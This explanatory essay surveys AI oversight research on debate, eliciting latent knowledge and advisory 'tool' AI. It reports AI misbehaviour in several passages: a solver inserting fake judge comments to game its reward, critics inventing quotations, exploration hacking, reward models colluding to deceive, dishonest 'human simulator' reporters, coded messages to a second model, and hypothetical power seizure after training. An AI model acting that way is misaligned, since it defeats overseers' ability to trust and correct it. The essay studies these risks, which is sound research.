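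The chance of catching a false claim shrinks with each level of the debate, but is still at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> after *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/64, and about 300 repetitions would give Bob a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking everything would mean judging 99<sup>3</sup>, or nearly a million, subclaims. Each debater's best strategy is now to be honest and follow the rules, whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better for these problems if human judgement is treated as a black box, which debaters can question but not look inside. The guarantee still depends on people answering the simplest questions correctly.

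The factory is a bad fit. To show that a design has no fatal flaw, Alice has to establish a long list of claims, and a mistake in any one of them is enough to overturn her conclusion. With 1,000 claims, ρ is 1,000, and random checks are no better than going through the whole list. She could make parts of the argument more robust by adding backups to the plant, so that an explosion would require three safeguards to fail together, but she would still have to show that she had thought of every way an explosion could start. If Bob already knows about a flaw, he can point to it, so the difficulty is with flaws that neither debater has found.

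### What else has to hold

Even perfect rules for debate would not be enough to show that a model is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would need to show about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs makes four main claims:

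1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the model gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small once the model is in use, because debate and retraining continue.
4. In this setting, errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

A model could undermine the first claim by never trying certain moves. Suppose both copies know about the hot-day reaction and tend to hide it from people. Bob could win by mentioning it, but training can't reward an objection he never makes. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Developers would need evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. They suggest continuing to train one debater against a fixed opponent to see if it finds much better arguments. Training might also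 cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues worried that two honest debaters would get worse at catching lies, so that one of them could start lying again and win for a while.

The second claim needs both a solution to obfuscated arguments and judges who don't all share the same biases. A judge may reject a true premise that both debaters take for granted, and Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Alice might also change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, and if the judge sees only the last step, the change might go unnoticed.

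As in RLHF, developers would train a reward model to predict people's verdicts, and that model would become a trusted part of the scheme. Irving and colleagues thought it could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Buhl and colleagues worry that a capable enough reward model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps colluding with the model it helps train. They suggest testing whether the reward model can deceive, which favours using a weak one if it is good enough at predicting verdicts.

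The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for about 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre and use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. A small share of wrong answers might be tolerable there, but not for the factory's owners, who will build only one plant and need it to be safe. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet, though they hope further research will change that.

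### Tests with weak judges

Irving and colleagues tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to show. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. This setting made it easier for the honest debater to win, since the debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them.

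Many later experiments also hid something from the judge, such as the text a question was about. Debate might help there only because the debaters quote the relevant passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this with a version without a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

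| Problems | Solver and critic (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
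| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique. A larger gap in *solving* the problems didn't predict success, since that gap was wider for the third pair in the table than for the first. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

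These results are some of the better evidence that an overseer can be useful well below *g*. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it considerably better at judging solutions. A single critique produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Even if the critic has to be a better classifier than the judge, people shouldn't necessarily just accept its verdict, because they may have no reason to trust it. The critics in this experiment had no reason to lie, so it doesn't show how well the judges would have coped with one that did.

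In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 decisions by human judges and many more by AI judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. In the basic debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. For people who heard only one consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

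The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers deliberately recruited about as many people with a mistaken view of the topic as with a correct one, so some of the gain came from raising people who started below chance to chance level. The people who heard a consultant also started from a better position. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but having them discuss the debate with each other did not help. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were more reliable, with 75% correct, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

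Reading debates did not consistently help AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate may help people oversee AI but that developers shouldn't assume it will help weak AI judges. This is a problem for the plan to replace the human judge with a model during training, at least if developers keep that model weak so that they can trust it.

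It is uncertain how much weaker the judge can be than the debaters. Engels and colleagues studied oversight through games between a Guard and a Houdini, including debate. They estimate that oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap in general ability widens, with the success rate in debate approaching the 50% expected from guessing. One way to deal with a wide gap is to divide it into steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted. But every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each would give only a 59% chance overall. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

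*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a collaborative method works better than adversarial debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models. The models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can check. The risk is that models rewarded for cooperating will agree on the same lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it for this reason.

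### Training by debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge assess models that were already trained. The original proposal was to train models with debate, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model as the reward. In one version the judge saw only the solution, while in another it also saw a critique by a second copy of the solver, trained alongside the first. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

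Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this manipulation didn't become common, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

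Peak accuracy was only about two points higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, so it helped train a model that was better at the task than it was (*v* was below *g*). But the solver also passed the judge's level without a critic, and most of the improvement came before debate made any difference. Debate mainly stopped the model from losing that improvement later in training. That could matter a lot for tasks with no answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

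Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then helped less, but letting the solver reply to it raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique. So further rounds may be worthwhile in training even though they added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. In another experiment, they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, with or without a critic, probably because solving the problems was an easier way to win than defending mistakes. They acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a much milder test than a goal the model has learned.

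With the weaker judge, the critics invented quotations from the solution and made their accusations in capital letters. In early trials with no word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, which the judge tended to favour. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They prevented it by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but a limit that short can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

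They then used the correct answers to test how much the critic could improve. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when they trained it only to do that. But it improved slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

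## Eliciting latent knowledge: an honest reporter attached to a powerful predictor

A debate can reveal the hot-day reaction only if one debater mentions it. If neither does, the knowledge may still be inside the model, which used it to predict how the plant would behave. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge are looking for a way to train models to report such facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, and argued that it would remain even if amplification and debate worked as well as anyone could hope.

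### The SmartVault

"Eliciting latent knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is the predictor, a model that takes what a security camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search picks actions whose predicted video scores well.

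Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A video of a diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating even if a glass copy has replaced the real diamond. The search may find such a plan because it scores well. More cameras would help for a while, but the owner would be in an arms race with the security system.

The predictor's internal calculations must in some sense contain information about the copy, since it could hardly have predicted the video correctly without it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose attaching a reporter, a second output that shares these calculations and answers questions in plain language. The owner asks whether the diamond would still be in the room and rejects any plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how it would disappear.

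An honest reporter would also solve a problem that amplification left open, that nobody may think of the right subquestion. If a predictor could foresee the plant's first ten years, the factory owners could ask the reporter whether anyone would die in an explosion there, without needing to suspect the hot-day reaction.

### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, perhaps with a weak AI running the vault and clumsy thieves trying to rob it, and hope it keeps answering honestly in cases that people can't follow. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor represents as happening into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

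Suppose the question is always "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gives up and leaves | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries off the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief carries off the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens | The theft, a hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No | Yes |
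| The thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, out of view | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters get full marks on the first three rows. Adding the fourth row to the training data would make things worse, because people would label it "yes" and the direct translator would lose a mark for answering honestly. Even rare mistakes of this kind can matter. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues think an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough.

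"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests possible remedies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, which the observers miss because they think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. Training would now penalize a reporter that copies the observers, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100. The reporter simulating the more thorough person would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

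The builder might then use AI assistants, trained by amplification or debate, to teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a neural network may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. People and their assistants could then know less than the predictor, and the bad reporter would simulate the best-informed person available.

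Another approach is to penalise features that only the human simulator should have. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, so developers could favour simpler reporters. But if the predictor represents the world in terms very unlike ours, translating them might be more complicated than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising to favour reporters that do less computation, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed.

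"Eliciting latent knowledge" also considers favouring reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before it has predicted the video. The honest reporter, called the direct translator, should need only the stage at which the diamond leaves the room. But a thief might first disable the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. Once the camera is disabled, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is still undecided. The dishonest reporter, which gives the answer the owner would believe, can then answer from an earlier stage than the honest one.

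These counterexamples describe what could go wrong in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that plain training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, but they wanted a method that didn't depend on luck.

### A trusted part that only translates

The reporter is the trusted part of this scheme, because the owner acts on its answers and can't check them independently. It can't replace the predictor because it has little knowledge of its own, just as a court interpreter can translate a chemist's testimony without being able to do the chemist's work. The component form of the redundancy argument therefore fails here.

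The reporter's ability can be well below *g*, and it lowers *v*, because rejecting a plan takes hardly any skill once an honest reporter has reported that the diamond will be gone. The limit of trust, *c*, describes the remaining difficulty less well. People could have a reporter of modest ability and still have no reason to trust it, because they couldn't tell whether it was a direct translator or a human simulator. A human simulator adds nothing, since the owner could have watched the video and reached the same conclusion.

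The reporter also has to be more reliable than an interpreter. A reporter that wrongly approves one bad plan in a million would be good enough for an owner choosing between ten plans. But a search through a billion bad plans would find about a thousand that the reporter wrongly approves, and might well select one of them if cheating is easier than guarding the diamond.

### The plan for Cakey

The redundancy argument applies again when we ask what else people could do with a method for making reporters honest. One reason Christiano and colleagues give for working on such a method is that they believe it could lead to a full solution of outer alignment, the problem of specifying a goal we would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue.

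They illustrate this with Cakey, an AI that learns to bake cakes by getting a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious each one is. Once it is clever enough, Cakey seizes power and forces people to rate all its cakes 10 forever. The plan is to get Cakey's skills and knowledge without training an AI that wants high ratings:

1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's. This uses imitative generalisation, which looks for whatever change to people's understanding would most improve their predictions.
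2. The best instructions may be impossible to understand, such as "run this enormous physics simulation". Solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge for the simulation, so that people can ask whether anybody in it is alive.
3. Write a procedure that the assisted person can use to score predicted futures. It should favour futures in which people are safe, have kept their options open and can decide later what they want.
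4. Train a reward model to predict these scores, and use it to train a new Cakey.

Christiano and colleagues thought step 2 contained much of the plan's difficulty. They called eliciting latent knowledge a good candidate for the subproblem containing all the "real meat" of alignment. If they are right, a scheme that assumes an honest reporter has already assumed most of what it was meant to achieve, as in the circular form of the redundancy argument. People who could build the reporter would also have less use for a vault in which they approve every plan, because they could instead give a powerful AI a goal worth pursuing.

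The reporter can still be a reasonable place to start. Christiano and colleagues chose the problem partly because it is narrower than alignment as a whole. A researcher can ask whether a proposed method would miss a stolen diamond without first settling what humans value or what makes something an agent.

### A goal built from delegation

It isn't obvious how answers about diamonds could help anyone score the distant future in step 3. Christiano and colleagues ask the reporter only for narrow honesty, meaning right answers to questions that would be unambiguous to anyone who knew the facts. "Has this person eaten today?" is such a question, but "Is this a good future?" is not. An appendix on indirect normativity, which means defining a goal through a procedure for working out what is good, suggests a way to manage with narrow answers:

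1. The AI considers many actions, each leading to a different version of the user tomorrow. The user asks the reporter what has happened to each of them and picks the one they would most like to delegate to. A version that missed a meal might lose to one that got fed.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would choose from the same set of possible futures, then whom the next person would choose, and so on for a long time.
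3. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

People later in the chain judge the distant future, after they have had more time to learn and think, so the present user never has to. The AI doesn't have to predict their conclusions in detail, because it can keep people safe and acquire resources for them to use once they have decided. Christiano and colleagues hope this reasoning is not much harder for an aligned AI than for one seeking power for itself, which would have to reason in a similar way about its own future copies.

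Mistakes could build up along the chain. If each daily choice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the chain somewhere permanently bad, the chance of that happening within a year would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues answer that ordinary life has the same risk, since what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow. That seems fair for honest mistakes, but few people in ordinary life have a very capable opponent trying to steer them.

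### What an honest reporter would leave undone

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this threat with a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips and shows somebody a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. They were healthy, well fed and free on every day in between. A narrowly honest reporter wouldn't flag the manipulation, because it worked in a way the person doesn't understand and has no words to ask about.

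In the proposed defence, the AI compares this person with versions of them who saw other advertisements. Before seeing any of the advertisements, the person would have been equally willing to become any of these versions. Almost none of the others values paperclips, so the AI can discount the one who does. Christiano and colleagues also describe a case where this comparison fails. If people need one particular mixture of gases to think clearly, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad, the comparison would favour the views of the mad. The AI would also need a rule that favours conditions like the ones people are adapted to, and would have to judge which conditions those are.

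The comparison also requires answers to counterfactual questions about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. An AI that plans by predicting the results of many possible actions already has some of these answers. It is less clear that it has them for other agents' choices, such as the marketer's. Christiano and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem after someone solved narrow elicitation.

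Even with a perfect goal, training might not produce an AI that pursues it. The new Cakey could behave well in training because that gets it a high score, then seize power once people start using it. Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques that solve their problem to help here too, because in both cases developers need a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same training score. If so, the method form of the redundancy argument is right, since the techniques that make the reporter honest would also make the powerful AI safe. But an AI waiting for its chance may be a harder case than a human simulator, because it has a reason to look for ways around the developers' tests, whereas the simulator has only learned the wrong rule for answering questions.

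The factory owners need much less than this. They want one safe plant, and an honest answer about whether it will explode would help them a great deal. They don't need a chain of future selves or a goal that a powerful AI could pursue forever. So the redundancy argument is strongest for people with ambitions on the scale of Cakey's, and even they would have several problems left to solve.

### Beliefs and other representations

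One critic argued that a reporter could fail even if it tried to report only what it found in the predictor, because it might mistake something else for the predictor's beliefs. A predictor for the vault has to track what the thief and a guard think, and it might also imagine what another well-informed AI would conclude. If that imagined AI agreed with the predictor throughout training, the reporter might learn to report the imagined AI's beliefs instead. A predictor could also consist of specialised parts that sometimes disagree. The critic compared looking for the beliefs of such a predictor to finding out what the US Senate thinks by asking the senator whose vote usually decides.

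Some of the predictor's beliefs may not be stored anywhere in particular, so the reporter would have to infer them. People watching a film do this when they work out how much time has passed between two scenes. But a student who skips chapters of a novel also makes inferences when writing a book report, and it is hard to say exactly what would make a reporter more like the viewer than the student.

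Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. One of their rough tests is whether some feature inside the model reliably tracks a fact and thereby improves the model's performance. This would rule out representations the model doesn't use, but perhaps not the thief's beliefs, which the predictor uses to predict what the thief will do. They also reply that the failures they have found don't depend on such subtle distinctions. A predictor that correctly predicts a convincing fake clearly knows that the diamond is gone. This is a good reason to begin with the clear cases, but solving them would not solve the critic's problem.

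### Prizes and an impossibility theorem

In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals. The organisers awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample already published. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

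One prizewinner imagined a thief who puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The thief takes one second to do this, then half a second, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "no" to "yes". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then change its state only slightly but greatly change the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

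Other winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help with this, but the reporter could also help by sending the second AI coded information, either through its choice of words or through made-up answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

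Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) still treated the problem as unsolved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, but stated it more precisely using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each variable, arrows from causes to effects, and special nodes for an AI's decisions and rewards. In their example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the AI's answers about sunshine are right.

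An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's best guess. In symbols, an answer *y* about a variable *Y* is honest if

Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other answer *y*′,

where Pr<sub>A</sub> stands for the AI's own probabilities and *o* for everything it observes.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about evaluators who reward whatever answer they believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in every situation will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. They call such an AI an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that judges only behaviour may still produce an evaluation simulator.

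The second result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between equally capable systems on other grounds, such as how much computing they do or what researchers find inside them. But honesty isn't guaranteed even when the AI's concepts match our own, since Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world using the same variables. They say that the results also apply to AI systems that aren't agents, including the honest predictor that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed.

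### Getting models to report what they know

Most experiments have studied easier versions of the problem, in which the researchers know the answer. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model answer as if its evaluator were better than any it had met in training. A small language model judged whether a user's one-digit sums were correct, and its reward for agreeing with a wrong sum depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. Each prompt described this suggestibility, which was never below 50% in training. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was 0% suggestible.

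The model trained with the descriptions agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. However, three of the nine training runs failed, and those models kept agreeing with users. This method might help a reporter if the model can predict well what an ideal evaluator would accept. But people can easily check one-digit sums, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the method would work on facts that people don't know.

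Another group of experiments uses models that have learned to hide things. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) created several, including one that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Models with such artificial secrets may be unusually easy to catch. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these topics but sometimes true ones, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

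The researchers asked 90 questions and had over 1,500 checked facts to compare the answers against. Across ten answers to each question, one model originally revealed 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated topics, it revealed 73%. Ordinary conversation data also made models more truthful, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the censorship. No technique removed every falsehood. When asked to judge one of its own answers as if another model had written it, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. These results may not extend to questions about a model itself, since *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about equally well.

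Researchers can also bypass the model's answers and look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for signs of recognition. The method starts from questions that the model can answer correctly. For each, it takes the activations for the right option and subtracts the average of those for the wrong options, and it then averages the results over all the questions:

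*w* = average of (*x*<sub>right</sub> − mean of *x*<sub>wrong</sub>).

For a new question, the method picks the option whose activations point furthest in the direction *w*. When eight models were told to hide answers they knew, the method found the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For questions the models couldn't answer, it scored 28% to 40%. Adding *w* to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model seems to use *w* when it answers.

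Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to evade the test can defeat it. The factory owners would have a more basic problem, because the main version of the test requires someone to include the right answer among the options. A second version collects possible answers from the model, so it could find the hot-day reaction only if that reaction appeared in the model's output at least once.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) comes closer to the original idea of a reporter. It describes models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. Their oracles still often invent details. One way to deal with this is to ask repeatedly and keep only answers that mostly agree. In a test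 with a secret word, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

An oracle can also do well by reconstructing the text the other model was reading and answering from it. This closely resembles the human simulator, because the right answers come from what anyone could have seen. Bauer and colleagues tried to write training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone, such as questions about what the model would think next.

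In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models at Anthropic, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the researchers checked indirectly. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

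This closely resembles the 2022 prizewinning idea of rewarding a reporter when a second AI can use its answers to guess the predictor's state. People don't grade the descriptions, so training doesn't directly reward saying what people would believe. But the old counterexample applies too, because the main training goal doesn't require words to have their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries, then penalised large departures from that starting point, which kept the descriptions readable. It is unclear whether this would be enough with much more training or a more capable model.

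The descriptions also contain false details, though their general themes are usually right. For example, a description might name a king from the correct dynasty whom the text never mentioned. If the factory's designer knew about the hot-day reaction, a tool like this might show that the designer was thinking about heat and the reactor. The owners couldn't rely on the details, but they would have good reason to send an engineer to look.

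## Tool AI and oracles: systems that advise but do not act

An engineer who inspects the reactor because of a description like that is using AI purely as a source of information. Some people have proposed using even very advanced AI only in this way, with the AI working out what to do and people deciding whether to do it. Here the redundancy argument supports the proposal, because a scheme with a powerful enough safe adviser doesn't need an agent, meaning a system that carries out its own plans.

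### Karnofsky's map software

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, didn't recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to work out a goal that a superintelligent agent could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of causing disaster, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the theory behind its goal. An error in the goal, or in the agent's picture of the world, might show up only after the agent had started changing things.

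His alternative was something like Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. If he doesn't like it, he can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program tells it to get its route accepted, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick him. He described the difference as two sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, using a fixed set of data. Then show the user that action, its likely effects and the other actions that score well.
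- **Agent:** Calculate which action would maximise the quantity, using the same data. Then carry it out.

The tool and the agent differ only in the second step, so in most software a programmer who can build the agent can also build the tool. Karnofsky thought a sufficiently general tool would be extraordinarily useful, and that people could use it to work out how to build a safe agent if they still wanted one.

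Critics had told Karnofsky that an AI adviser would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could recommend an experiment and explain why, leaving people to run it. Others expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and they thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that people could stop the process after a set number of rounds and have it produce a new tool.

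### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the same year. He allowed that tools might turn out to be the best idea, but argued that they were much less simple than they sounded, and that building one safely would take nearly the same team and the same insights as building a safe agent. Either system needs a model of the world and has to find the user in that model before it can do anything for them.

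Yudkowsky then listed what a general version of Google Maps would have to do: understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain its choice. Karnofsky had described each step in a few words of English, but nobody knew how to build a system that could do it. Yudkowsky thought that an instruction to make suggestions without acting was "in the end, just more English".

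Searching for plans is harder than the map example suggests. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube takes at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An adviser that improved on this would have to do original research and write its own programs, not just score a list of routes.

Explanation is harder too. If a chess program recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an adviser recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify even how the protein folds. Developers could reward the adviser for plans that people understand, but a reader of Karnofsky's post described how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the adviser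 replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and ends their life. The reply meets the request, because the disease is gone at no cost, and it was an accurate prediction that the patient understood. Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate explanations would give the adviser an incentive to say false things that lead people to the right action.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers rearrange their memory, cars correct skids, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, all without waiting for human approval. People notice the programs that require their input, but asking a person is often too slow or adds too little. Finally, he argued that choosing between such designs requires specialists, much as choosing between charities does.

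The two men continued in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to describe a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design that weighs up every program that could have produced its observations. Yudkowsky pointed out that these programs only have to predict the next observation. One might represent the world as atoms and another in terms nobody would recognise, so it would not be obvious where to find a plan's effects on people. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't work the way his mind does either, yet its designers gave it a display he can use. Christiano, Cotra and Xu later built the SmartVault example around much the same difficulty that Yudkowsky had raised.

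### What the person in the middle adds

Yudkowsky said he had thought a good deal about whether a plan is safer if a person has to carry it out, but could not state the benefit precisely. Much of the benefit seems to depend on *v*, the ability needed to check the advice. A driver can check a route in a few seconds, and a bad route wastes an hour, so the driver is a real safeguard even if the software is unreliable. Owners who ask for a factory design get millions of pages. If they can't judge the design, they will build what the adviser recommends, and a fatal flaw will do as much damage as if an AI agent had hired the builders.

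People add some safety even when they can't follow the whole plan. Builders might refuse to disconnect a fire alarm, and an adviser with no access to other computers can't copy itself onto one unless somebody helps. So the owners could reasonably accept advice from a more capable system than they would allow to act, though perhaps not from one capable enough to design the factory.

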